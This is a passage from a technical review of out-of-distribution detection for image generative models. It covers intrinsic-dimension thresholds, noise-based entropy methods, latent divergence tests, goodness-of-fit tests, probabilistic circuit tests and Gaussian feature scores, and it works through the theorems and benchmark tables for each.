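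The effect is much stronger in a space with as many dimensions as an image. Suppose a foreign component is ten times thinner than the genuine one in 1,000 of the 3,072 directions and equally wide in the rest. Its average log-density is about 2,303 nats higher (1,000 × ln 10), and a weight of one in a billion subtracts only 21 nats. The remaining difference is close to the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in 2018. The thinner component also has 2,303 nats less entropy, so low dimension is an extreme form of low entropy.

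The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of a point is the dimension of the surface on which the data around it lie. Points on a circle in the plane have LID 1. A dataset can consist of several surfaces, so its LID can differ from point to point. Kamkari and colleagues apply LID to a density model by using the surfaces around which the model concentrates its probability. Near x, the probability within a small radius grows roughly as the radius raised to the power LID. If two points have equal density and their surfaces are equally thick, the point with lower LID therefore has less probability around it. Kamkari and colleagues describe this link as heuristic and do not prove a detection guarantee from it.

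The geometry alone also doesn't explain why a model would place a thin, dense region exactly where the foreign images lie. To explain this for flows, they rely on earlier findings that the architecture responds mainly to fine local patterns, which many kinds of image share. They conjecture that other models behave similarly.

### A second threshold

For a flow, the estimator uses the Jacobian of the map from codes to images. The Jacobian's singular values measure how much the map stretches small steps in different directions. The estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of singular values above a cutoff τ. An invertible map has no singular value of exactly zero, so the estimate depends on the choice of τ.

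For a diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues adapt a method by Stanczuk and colleagues. They make many copies of x, add a little noise to each, and use the network to estimate the gradient of the log-density at each noisy copy. These gradients point back towards the surface at right angles to it, so the number of independent directions among them estimates how many dimensions the surface lacks. Subtracting that number from the dimension of the image space gives an estimate of the LID.

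They choose τ without using out-of-distribution data, by matching the average LID on 80 training images to an estimate from principal component analysis of neighbouring training points. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the flow-based detector's AUROC to 0.936, from 0.730 with a fixed cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰.

The detector accepts an input only if both its log-likelihood and its LID exceed their thresholds. The table compares this rule with the likelihood alone.

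| Training set | Foreign set | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST (letters and digits) | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
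| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The second threshold corrects the classic reversals but adds little when the foreign images are about as complex as the training images, as with CIFAR-100. LID cannot replace the likelihood. With the flow trained on SVHN, LID alone had an AUROC of 0.014 on CIFAR-10, because the more complex CIFAR-10 images had higher LIDs.

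These AUROCs are somewhat inflated because many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the calculation uses the pair with the highest power against the foreign set being tested. A user who does not know the foreign source must decide in advance how to divide the permitted false alarms between the two tests. The method also includes the likelihood test as a special case, so apart from small numerical errors it cannot score worse than the likelihood alone.

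In the Gaussian example, the shrunken Gaussian has low entropy but not low dimension. The simplest exact flow for P leaves every input unchanged, so all its singular values are 1 and every point has LID 3,072. The second threshold then has no effect, and the detector misses the shrunken Gaussian just as Bishop's rule does. It would also miss a foreign source confined to a thin surface, because the estimator measures the geometry of the model rather than that of the foreign data. The method depends on the learned model forming thin, dense regions around foreign images.

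### Adding entropy with noise

Kim and Yoon change the inputs rather than the model or the likelihood score. They cannot control KL(Q||P_θ) without knowing Q, but they can raise the entropy of out-of-distribution inputs by adding noise. They first tried this with Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, adding Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images. The AUROC of the likelihood approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels.

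Their Theorem 3.1 gives a lower bound on the effect. It uses the entropy power of a source in d dimensions,

N(Q) = e^(2H(Q)/d) / (2πe),

which is the variance per coordinate of a Gaussian with independent, equally spread coordinates and the same entropy as Q. The entropy power inequality states that the entropy power of a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate has entropy power σ², so the noisy source Q′ satisfies

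H(Q′) ≥ (d/2) log[2πe(N(Q) + σ²)].

Substituting this into the identity for the gap, and dropping KL(Q′||P_θ) because it cannot be negative, gives the theorem. In terms of entropy powers it reads

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q′[log p_θ] ≥ (d/2) log[(N(Q) + σ²)/N(P)] − KL(P||P_θ).

For the shrunken Gaussian, N(Q) is 0.81, N(P) is 1 and the model has no fitting error. The bound is therefore 1,536 × ln(0.81 + σ²), which rises from −323.7 nats without noise to zero at σ² = 0.19. There, Q′ has variance 1 in every coordinate and is identical to P, so the true gap is also zero and no detector can do better than chance. With σ² = 0.25, the bound is 89.5 nats, the true gap is 92.2 nats and the AUROC is about 0.95.

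The bound can be far less accurate for other sources. The source of absolute values has an entropy power of 0.25, so the bound stays negative until σ² reaches 0.75. With noise of variance 0.05, the true gap is already 76.8 nats, but the bound is −1,849 nats.

In the Gaussian example, noise of variance σ² lowers the average score of any source by 1,536σ² nats, so adding equal noise to all inputs leaves the gap unchanged. Noise helps detection only if foreign inputs receive more of it than genuine ones, but a real detector does not know which inputs are foreign.

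Theorem 4.1 covers this case. It assumes that the noise scales σ_P for genuine inputs and σ_Q for foreign inputs are positive random variables, independent of the inputs themselves. Let P′ be the noisy version of P, and let ν_1, …, ν_d be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of P. The gap between the average scores under P′ and Q′ is then at least

(d/2) log[(N(Q) + exp E[log σ_Q²]) / (∏(ν_i + E[σ_P²]))^(1/d)] − KL(P′||P_θ).

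The numerator again comes from the entropy power inequality, and the denominator from the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance. The last term is a penalty for perturbing genuine inputs, because the model was fitted to P, not P′. In the Gaussian example, if genuine inputs receive noise of variance 0.05, the bound becomes positive when the noise variance for foreign inputs exceeds 0.241, while the true gap becomes positive at 0.240.

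### From averages to rankings

Both theorems concern average scores, not rankings. Suppose 90% of foreign inputs come from the shrunken Gaussian and 10% from a Gaussian with variance 7. This mixture has about 8 nats more entropy than P, so Theorem 3.1 guarantees a positive gap with practically no noise. The true gap is 659 nats in the desired direction, but almost all the shrunken draws score higher than genuine inputs, and the AUROC is only about 0.10.

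For the shrunken Gaussian with noise of variance 0.25, the variances of both scores are known, so Chebyshev's inequality guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.61. Kim and Yoon's theorems do not bound the variance of foreign scores, so they do not guarantee a minimum AUROC or a minimum power at any false-alarm rate.

### Noise scaled by similarity

The method that Kim and Yoon build on this theory, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), sets the noise level by comparing each input with the training data:

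1. Pass every training image through ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store its features in a memory bank. Unusually large feature values are clipped.
2. For a test image, find λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored features.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to each pixel value.
4. Flag the image if the flow gives the noisy version a low log-likelihood.

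An image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise of standard deviation 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 receives 0.16. The noise therefore depends on the image, which violates the independence assumption of Theorem 4.1. Kim and Yoon call this assumption an idealisation. The theorem also does not prove that foreign images have lower similarities, which is a premise about the classifier's features.

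A variant, SPEM-noise, discards the image after computing λ, gives the flow only the noise, and uses 0.1 in place of 0.4. The table shows the AUROCs with ResFlow, including those of a detector that uses λ alone.

| Training set | Foreign set | Likelihood | SPEM | SPEM-noise | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.0256 | 0.9915 | 0.9942 | 0.9954 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.0277 | 0.9359 | 0.9460 | 0.9530 |
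| CelebA | SVHN | 0.0163 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.6346 | 0.9830 | 0.9876 | 0.9894 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.8797 | 0.9206 | 0.9440 | 0.9445 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.9967 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.9988 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.5819 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.9786 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

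SPEM improves on likelihood for all ten pairs. Kim and Yoon describe the first five as known failures of likelihood, but in this experiment likelihood falls below chance only on the three with SVHN as foreign data.

### How much the similarity feature contributes

Kim and Yoon interpret the noise-only result as evidence that entropy, rather than image content, determines how a flow ranks its inputs. The construction allows a simpler reading, that the noise-only score is an estimate of λ. The score depends on the image only through λ, so it cannot contain information about the source that λ lacks. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of a noise vector gives its standard deviation to within about 1.3%, so a flow that gives lower likelihoods to stronger noise ranks images almost exactly by λ. In the table, the noise-only AUROC never exceeds that of λ alone.

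The Gaussian example also shows why removing the image can help. With SPEM, the gap between average scores is the original gap plus a part due to the noise, and SPEM-noise keeps only the noise part. Removing the image therefore improves the gap exactly when the original gap was negative, as in a likelihood reversal. Kim and Yoon prove an approximate version of this result for models whose log-density has limited curvature. For the shrunken Gaussian, their theorem guarantees an improvement if the two noise variances add up to less than 0.19.

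They acknowledge that the similarity feature is strong and write, "we do not claim that SPEM surpasses λ-only". They consider the likelihood from the same flow the fair comparison for the entropy mechanism. They also compare SPEM with a nearest-neighbour detector in the same feature space, and SPEM matches or beats it on seven of the ten pairs. SPEM's clearest advantages, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against SVHN, depend on clipping the features. Without clipping, its scores drop to 0.954 and 0.847, below the nearest-neighbour scores of 0.971 and 0.867.

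On MNIST-C, which contains MNIST digits corrupted in 15 ways, SPEM does slightly better than λ alone on most corruptions that change the entropy, such as fog. It does slightly worse on rotation, scaling and translation, which mostly preserve entropy. This pattern agrees with the theory, but the largest gain in AUROC is only 0.009.

To test whether the flow adds anything when similarity is a weak signal, Kim and Yoon replaced the measured λ with random numbers drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05 and a mean of 0.65 for genuine images and 0.60 for foreign ones. With SVHN as training data, the random λ alone had an AUROC of about 0.76 on each of three foreign sets. SPEM reached 0.816 on CIFAR-10, 0.819 on CIFAR-100 and 0.785 on CelebA, so the flow did add information. But the likelihood without added noise already scores at least 0.995 on all three, so the noise removed much more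 of the flow's information than the weak similarity signal added.

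## Measuring divergence in latent or feature space

A likelihood reduces an image to one number, so a source can differ greatly from the genuine data and still produce the same likelihoods. A normalizing flow also gives each image a code z = f(x), and training pushes the codes of genuine images towards a standard Gaussian, called the prior. Yufeng Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing the distribution of the codes with the prior. They argue that a source far from P must produce codes far from the prior, whether its likelihoods are high, low or the same as those of genuine data.

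### Divergence under an invertible map

An f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average of φ(p(x)/q(x)) under Q, where p and q are their densities and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. KL divergence and total variation both have this form. An invertible map does not change the density ratio at any point, so it does not change the average. So if P and Q are the distributions of genuine and foreign data, and P_Z and Q_Z are the distributions of their codes under an invertible encoder, then D(P_Z, Q_Z) = D(P, Q) for every f-divergence D.

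Now suppose that D also satisfies the triangle inequality, as total variation does, and let N be the prior. Then

D(P, Q) = D(P_Z, Q_Z) ≤ D(P_Z, N) + D(Q_Z, N),

and therefore D(Q_Z, N) ≥ D(P, Q) − D(P_Z, N). For example, if the total variation between genuine and foreign data is 0.99 and the genuine codes lie within 0.05 of the prior, the foreign codes lie at least 0.94 from it. In the Gaussian example, a perfect flow can leave every input unchanged. The source of absolute values then has codes at a total variation of 1 − 2^−3,072 from the prior, although its likelihoods match those of genuine data.

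The flow maps the prior to the model's distribution P_θ, so the same inequality holds for distributions over images: TV(Q, P_θ) ≥ TV(P, Q) − TV(P, P_θ). This inequality holds for any generative model, but a flow makes the divergence more convenient to measure, because the comparison in latent space is with a Gaussian instead of a complicated distribution over images.

The fit has to be very good for the inequality to help. Training lowers KL(P||P_θ), but Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation below 0.1 only when that divergence is below 0.02 nats for a whole image. For an image with 3,072 dimensions, this is about 0.00001 bits per dimension.

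#### Where the proof stops

KL divergence is unchanged by an invertible map, but it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue less formally that the reverse divergence should be small, because training makes KL(P_Z||N) small and the genuine codes look Gaussian. They then treat P_Z and N as interchangeable and conclude that KL(Q_Z||N) is about as large as KL(Q_Z||P_Z).

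This last step can fail even if both divergences between P_Z and N are tiny. Let P be the standard Gaussian, let Q be the source of absolute values, and suppose a flow learns a mixture with weight 0.99999 on P and 0.00001 on Q. Then KL(P||P_θ) is at most 0.00001 nats and KL(P_θ||P) is at most 0.021 nats, but KL(Q||P_θ) is at most 11.5 nats while KL(Q||P) is 2,129 nats. The total variation between Q and the model is almost the same as between Q and P, so the version with the triangle inequality still holds.

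The argument also requires KL(Q||P) to be large. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that each image belongs to only one of the two datasets, so the divergence can be arbitrarily large. By the same reasoning, the divergence between the training and test images of CIFAR-10 would be large, although both come from the same source.

Even the first step fails for an ordinary VAE, because its encoder maps images to codes with far fewer coordinates, and a theorem of Brouwer rules out a continuous map with a continuous inverse between spaces of different dimension. Different images can then share a code, which can reduce the divergence. If an encoder recorded only the square of each coordinate in the Gaussian example, the source of absolute values would have the same distribution of codes as genuine data.

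The experiments with flows have a similar gap. The images have 3,072 coordinates, but the Glow codes that Zhang and colleagues describe have only 4 × 4 × 48 = 768. Glow normally sets aside part of the code at intermediate layers, so the test apparently uses only the last part. Dropping coordinates can only lower a divergence, and the theorem does not quantify the decrease.

### KL divergence between Gaussians

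In a separate paper, Zhang and colleagues prove how much symmetry KL divergence has when both distributions are Gaussian. A linear change of coordinates turns one of them into the standard Gaussian. If the means are equal and the other Gaussian has variances λ_1, …, λ_n along its principal directions, the divergence from it to the standard Gaussian is

½ Σ (λ_i − ln λ_i − 1).

Exchanging the two Gaussians replaces each λ_i with 1/λ_i. The two divergences differ most when all the difference lies in a single direction, so the general problem reduces to one dimension. Suppose KL(N₁||N₂) ≤ ε, and let w be the smaller solution of w − ln w = 1 + 2ε. Then

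KL(N₂||N₁) ≤ ½(1/w + ln w − 1).

Zhang and colleagues express w using the Lambert W function, the inverse of xe^x. Replacing w with the larger solution gives the smallest possible reverse divergence, KL(N₂||N₁), when KL(N₁||N₂) is at least ε. Neither result depends on the number of dimensions.

| KL in one direction (nats) | Smallest possible in the other | Largest possible in the other |
|---|---|---|
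| 0.01 | 0.0088 | 0.0115 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 6.6 × 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 5 × 10⁸⁶⁸ |

Small divergences are therefore nearly symmetric. (For small ε the upper limit is about ε + (4/3)ε^1.5. The paper prints 2 in place of 4/3, which gives a looser but still valid upper bound.) This symmetry is already lost at 10 nats, which is only 0.005 bits per dimension for a 3,072-dimensional image. To reach the limit in that row, one Gaussian's variance must be 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the other's in one direction, while all other directions agree. Zhang and colleagues expect divergences in practice to stay far below the limit. The shrunken Gaussian supports this expectation, because its difference from P is spread evenly over all coordinates. Its divergence from P is 31.8 nats in one order and 36.6 in the other, while the theorem's limit is 6 × 10²⁷.

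They also prove a relaxed triangle inequality. Suppose KL(N₁||N₂) ≤ ε₁ and KL(N₂||N₃) ≤ ε₂. Let v₁ and v₂ be the larger solutions of v − ln v = 1 + 2ε for the two values of ε, and let w₂ be the smaller solution for ε₂. Then

KL(N₁||N₃) < ε₁ + ε₂ + ½[(v₁ − 1)(v₂ − 1) + v₂(√(2ε₁) + √(2ε₂/w₂))²].

When ε₁ and ε₂ are small, the right-hand side is close to 2ε₁ + 2ε₂ + 4√(ε₁ε₂). The paper gives 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), which is never smaller. The bound is about 0.10 nats when ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01 nats, but about 138 nats when both are 1 nat.

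Zhang and colleagues use these theorems to argue that foreign codes must be far from the prior when both kinds of code are Gaussian, but the theorems support a much weaker conclusion. If KL(P_Z||N) is 1 nat and KL(P_Z||Q_Z) is 1,000 nats, the relaxed triangle inequality guarantees that KL(N||Q_Z) is at least about 1.7 nats. The symmetry theorem then guarantees only that KL(Q_Z||N) is at least 0.5 nats, though the true value may be far larger.

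### Testing a group of images

To turn the idea into a detector, Yufeng Zhang and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the codes of a group of images and compute its divergence from the prior. If the fitted Gaussian has mean μ and covariance Σ in n dimensions, the score is

½(−log |Σ| + Tr Σ + μᵀμ − n).

Low variances raise the first term and high variances raise the second, so the score responds to sources that are either less or more spread out than genuine data. Even if the codes are not Gaussian, the score computed from their true mean and covariance is a lower bound on KL(Q_Z||N), because the Gaussian has the lowest KL divergence from the prior among all distributions with a given mean and covariance. A large score therefore implies a large divergence. For the source of absolute values, the score is 1,555 nats and the true divergence is 2,129 nats.

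Zhang and colleagues checked normality with a version of the Shapiro–Wilk test on 2,000 images per dataset. The test did not reject normality for genuine codes under any of their four Glow models, or for most foreign datasets with variance similar to or lower than that of the training data. For example, the p-value for SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model was 0.25. The test rejected normality for CelebA under the SVHN model. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear departure from normality, and it can miss many kinds of dependence between 768 coordinates.

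The lower bound requires accurate estimates of the mean and covariance, which cannot be obtained from small groups. In 768 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has a determinant of zero unless the group has at least 769 images. The improved method therefore splits each code into 48 vectors of 16 coordinates, one for each channel, pools the vectors from all images in the group, and fits a single 16-dimensional Gaussian. The divergence of a whole code from the prior equals the dependence between its vectors plus the sum of their separate divergences. Dropping the dependence and pooling the vectors can only lower the result, so a large population value is still good evidence of divergence from the prior.

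The table compares the AUROCs of this method with those of the typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues. Some of the out-of-distribution datasets had their contrast adjusted so that their likelihoods match those of the in-distribution data.

| Training set | Foreign set | Divergence, 5 images | Typicality, 5 images | Divergence, 10 images | Typicality, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.998 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
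| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1.000 | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10, edited | 0.970 | 0.316 | 0.993 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, edited | 1.000 | 0.335 | 1.000 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.900 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, edited | 0.720 | 0.409 | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.072 | 1.000 | 0.017 |
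| CelebA | SVHN | 1.000 | 0.787 | 1.000 | 0.866 |

The divergence score does best when in-distribution and out-of-distribution images have the same likelihoods, which is where the typicality test is weak. Typicality does slightly better on unedited images under the CIFAR-10 model. Zhang and colleagues admit that the CelebA comparison may be unfair to typicality, because their model scored the training faces differently from the test faces.

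CIFAR-100 remains hard to tell from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of only about 0.70 for groups of 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the flow, which did not generate recognisable CIFAR-10 images, so its latent codes for real CIFAR-10 images may be too far from the prior for their argument to apply. A different score, based on the spread of the correlations between coordinates, exceeded 0.90 with groups of 250.

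They also applied the score without splitting to VAEs, for which they have no theorem. It still worked, and on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 its AUROC exceeded 0.98 with groups of 150, much higher than with the flow. The VAE results improved sharply once the groups had more images than the codes had coordinates. With 16-dimensional codes for SVHN, for example, the AUROC on ImageNet was 0.893 for groups of 10 and 1.000 for groups of 25. The covariance estimate is singular for the smaller groups, which may explain much of the difference. The typicality test had an AUROC of 1.000 at both sizes, but this dropped to 0.279 on ImageNet images with edited contrast.

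### Testing one image

Splitting the code also lets us score a single image, since one image supplies 48 vectors. But those vectors all come from one draw from Q, so we can't use them to measure how Q varies from image to image. The score is also noisy. Even if an image's code were an exact draw from the prior, the Gaussian fitted to its 48 vectors would have an average divergence of about 1.8 nats.

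A large divergence between P and Q does not guarantee that a given test will detect single images from Q. In the Gaussian example, a foreign source could draw from P and then change the signs of the 3,072 coordinates to match a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses. The all-plus pattern gives the source of absolute values. Every pattern gives a source 2,129 nats from P, but the average of all 2^3,072 sources is exactly P. A single-input test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has an average power of 5% over the patterns, and its power is 5% or less for at least one of them. Two images from the same source are enough to detect it, because their signs agree in every coordinate, while the signs of two genuine images agree in only about half.

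For single images, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the input-complexity score of Serrà and colleagues.

| Training set | Foreign set | Divergence | Input complexity, same Glow model | Input complexity, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.852 | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.839 | 0.563 | 0.716 |
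| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.541 | 0.509 | 0.736 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 0.438 | – |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.550 | – |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.947 | 0.839 | – |

The divergence score performs best in every comparison that uses the same Glow model. However, the input complexity results that Serrà and colleagues published, using a modified Glow, are better on three of the four out-of-distribution datasets for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why input complexity did worse with the standard model.

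### Goodness-of-fit tests on a single code

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, developed a method for single images. It uses a continuous normalizing flow, which moves each image along a deterministic path to a point in noise space. For a 32 by 32 colour image, this point has 3,072 coordinates. If the point comes from the standard Gaussian prior, its coordinates are independent draws from the same one-dimensional Gaussian, and statisticians have many tests for such a sample.

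The method, called SITN, computes two statistics:

1. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the 3,072 values with the normal curve, with extra weight on the tails. A wrong mean, variance or shape raises it.
2. The second statistic comes from a Fourier transform of the code, which measures the power at each frequency. For independent Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the power is about equal to its mean. Correlations between coordinates concentrate power at some frequencies and raise the ratio of the two.

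SITN converts each statistic to its rank among genuine calibration images and uses the higher of the two ranks as the score. The source of absolute values fails the first test because none of its coordinates are negative. If the signs instead follow an irregular pattern with about as many pluses as minuses, the values again look like a Gaussian sample and show no obvious correlation, so SITN would usually miss the source.

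Bomatter and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms. They use half of n calibration images to rank the two statistics and the other half to set the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration images, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

Two steps in the proof can each fail with probability δ, so as written it supports a confidence level of 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.1 and n = 5,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 validation set used, a target of 5% gives a limit of 18%, though the measured rates were close to the target. Conformal p-values computed from the second half would give an exact limit of 5% on average over calibration sets. Neither limit requires a good flow, because the calibration uses genuine images.

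The power analysis covers only foreign sources whose codes follow a Gaussian with variance a² in every coordinate. It assumes a perfect flow and an infinite calibration set. In the Gaussian example, a = 0.9 gives the shrunken Gaussian, which a two-sided likelihood test already detects. Within this family, the power depends mainly on the Anderson–Darling test, and Bomatter and colleagues give no numerical lower bound on that power. Their printed density for these sources mistakenly uses the length of the image instead of the length of its code, and it omits a factor of ½ in the exponent.

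The evidence for power against real images is therefore experimental. These AUROCs are for single images and use one flow per training set.

| Training set | Foreign set | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
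| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. SITN's lowest AUROC, 0.60, was for changes in contrast.

The flow also left large patches of constant background visible in the noise for the most suspicious images, even when the image came from CIFAR-10. Those codes are not Gaussian, so SITN flags some genuine images because of a defect in the model. Calibration keeps the overall false-alarm rate at its target, but this requires a higher threshold, which lowers power against foreign images.

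### Batches and probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a generative model that combines simple distributions over single variables, step by step, through products and weighted averages. Every node in the circuit gives a probability for some subset of the variables, and the root gives the probability of the whole input. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) use the probabilities at many nodes to test a batch, whereas earlier methods for circuits used only the root.

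They collect the probabilities at the selected nodes in a vector L(x) and define the distance between two sources P and Q as the length of the difference between their average vectors, ||E_P[L] − E_Q[L]||. They prove that this equals the largest difference between the averages of any function a·L(x) with ||a|| ≤ 1, because a·(E_P[L] − E_Q[L]) is largest when a points in the direction of the difference. The distance is therefore an integral probability metric, which is a distance defined as the largest difference in averages over some class of functions.

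For example, suppose a circuit has two independent binary variables, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9. The average probability at the root is 0.672 for genuine data from P. A foreign source that always sets the first variable to 1, and the second to 1 with probability 0.809, has the same average at the root. But its average probabilities at the two lower nodes are 0.90 and 0.747, compared with 0.82 for both under P, so the distance is 0.108.

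For suitably structured circuits, Bhumika K and colleagues show how to compute the mean and covariance of L(x) exactly, without sampling. If Σ is this covariance and T is the batch size, the test flags a batch when its distance from the circuit's mean exceeds about

√(Tr Σ/T + (z/T)√(2 Tr Σ²)),

where z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. In the two-variable example the threshold for 100 inputs is 0.074, so the test will usually flag a batch from the foreign source.

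The results for the moments are exact, but the threshold is an approximation for large batches. It also replaces a sum of squared Gaussian variables with a single Gaussian. The test works only for discrete variables, and its power is not guaranteed against every Q, because different sources can have the same average vector and therefore a distance of zero.

Bhumika K and colleagues emphasise that the test needs no held-out genuine data. However, the threshold is correct for data drawn from the circuit, and genuine data differ from those data wherever the circuit fits badly. The threshold shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, so the test will eventually reject genuine batches if the circuit has even a small error in the average of L. Bhumika K and colleagues report better detection on tabular data and MNIST than tests based on root likelihood, typicality or kernels, but the test still depends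 on how well the circuit fits.

### Gaussian models of classifier features

Instead of codes from a flow, Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the features in the last hidden layer of a trained image classifier. They assume that the features of each class i follow a Gaussian with its own mean μ_i, and that all classes share a covariance matrix Σ. The Mahalanobis distance

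d(h, μ_i) = √((h − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_i))

measures how far a feature vector h lies from a class mean in units of the spread in that direction. Their score, GEM, combines the distances to all k classes:

GEM(h) = log Σ_i exp(−½ d(h, μ_i)²).

If the assumptions hold and all classes are equally common, GEM equals the log-density of the features plus a constant. Morteza and Li call GEM optimal because they define the ideal detector as one that thresholds this density. Such a detector applies Bishop's rule to features, so it is the best test against a known foreign source only under certain conditions, such as when the foreign features are uniformly distributed.

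An earlier method used only the nearest class mean. Its corresponding score, −½ times the smallest squared distance, is never more than log k below GEM for k classes, or 4.6 for 100 classes. Unsurprisingly, the two perform almost identically. With CIFAR-100 as the genuine data and a 5% false-alarm rate, both detected an average of 43.0% of the images across six foreign datasets. The energy score, which applies the same log-sum-exp formula to the classifier's raw outputs, detected 26.4%. On CIFAR-10, the energy score detected the most, at 67.0%, compared with 63.0% for the nearest-class score and 62.8% for GEM.

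#### Bounds on the score difference

The theorem assumes that out-of-distribution features also follow a Gaussian, with mean μ_out and the same covariance Σ. It is about S(h) = Σ_i exp(−½ d(h, μ_i)²), the exponential of GEM. Let α_i be half the Mahalanobis distance between μ_i and μ_out.

The first bound uses Gaussian concentration. Draw a ball of radius α_i around μ_out. Inside the ball, every point is at least α_i from μ_i, so class i adds at most exp(−α_i²/2) to S. Outside, it adds at most 1. The average of S over foreign data is therefore at most

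Σ_i [P_out(outside the ball of radius α_i) + exp(−α_i²/2)],

which approaches zero as the foreign mean moves away from every class.

The second bound limits the difference between the two averages:

E_in[S] − E_out[S] ≤ Σ_i α_i.

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. The KL divergence between Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between their means, so the total variation between class i and the foreign data is at most α_i. Each term of S lies between 0 and 1, so its average differs between the two by at most the total variation. Averaging over the genuine classes and adding the k terms gives the result. The bound implies that detection is hard when the distances are small, but it does not guarantee a large difference when they are large.

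Both bounds are very loose for realistic numbers of features. With one class in 512 dimensions, the average of S is 2^−256, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸, even for genuine data, because typical points are far from their own mean. The first bound drops below this value only when the foreign mean is about 74 units away. At a distance of 15, the score detects practically every foreign input with a 5% false-alarm rate, but the second bound still allows a difference of 7.5.

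More classes can also cause a reversal without any error in the model. Morteza and Li study k class means at distance r from the origin, in mutually perpendicular directions, with foreign data centred at the origin and unit variances throughout. Evaluating their formula for the difference gives

E_in[S] − E_out[S] = 2^(−d/2) (1 − e^(−r²/4)) (1 − (k − 1)e^(−r²/4)),

where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 classes, this is negative when r is below 4.3, so foreign data have a higher average density than genuine data. They lie near the middle of all the classes, and each class adds a little density there. In simulations with r = 10, Morteza and Li found that detection became worse as they increased the number of classes from 10 to 100 or the number of dimensions from 100 to 1,000.

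#### A certificate for a whole ball

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, bound a classifier's confidence for every input in a ball instead of an average over a source. Their classifier includes a density p_in for genuine data and a density p_out for foreign data, both mixtures of Gaussians. Where p_out dominates, the predicted probabilities of the M classes approach 1/M. If the two sources are equally common and b is an upper limit on p_in/p_out throughout the ball, no class can have a probability above

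(1/M + b)/(1 + b).

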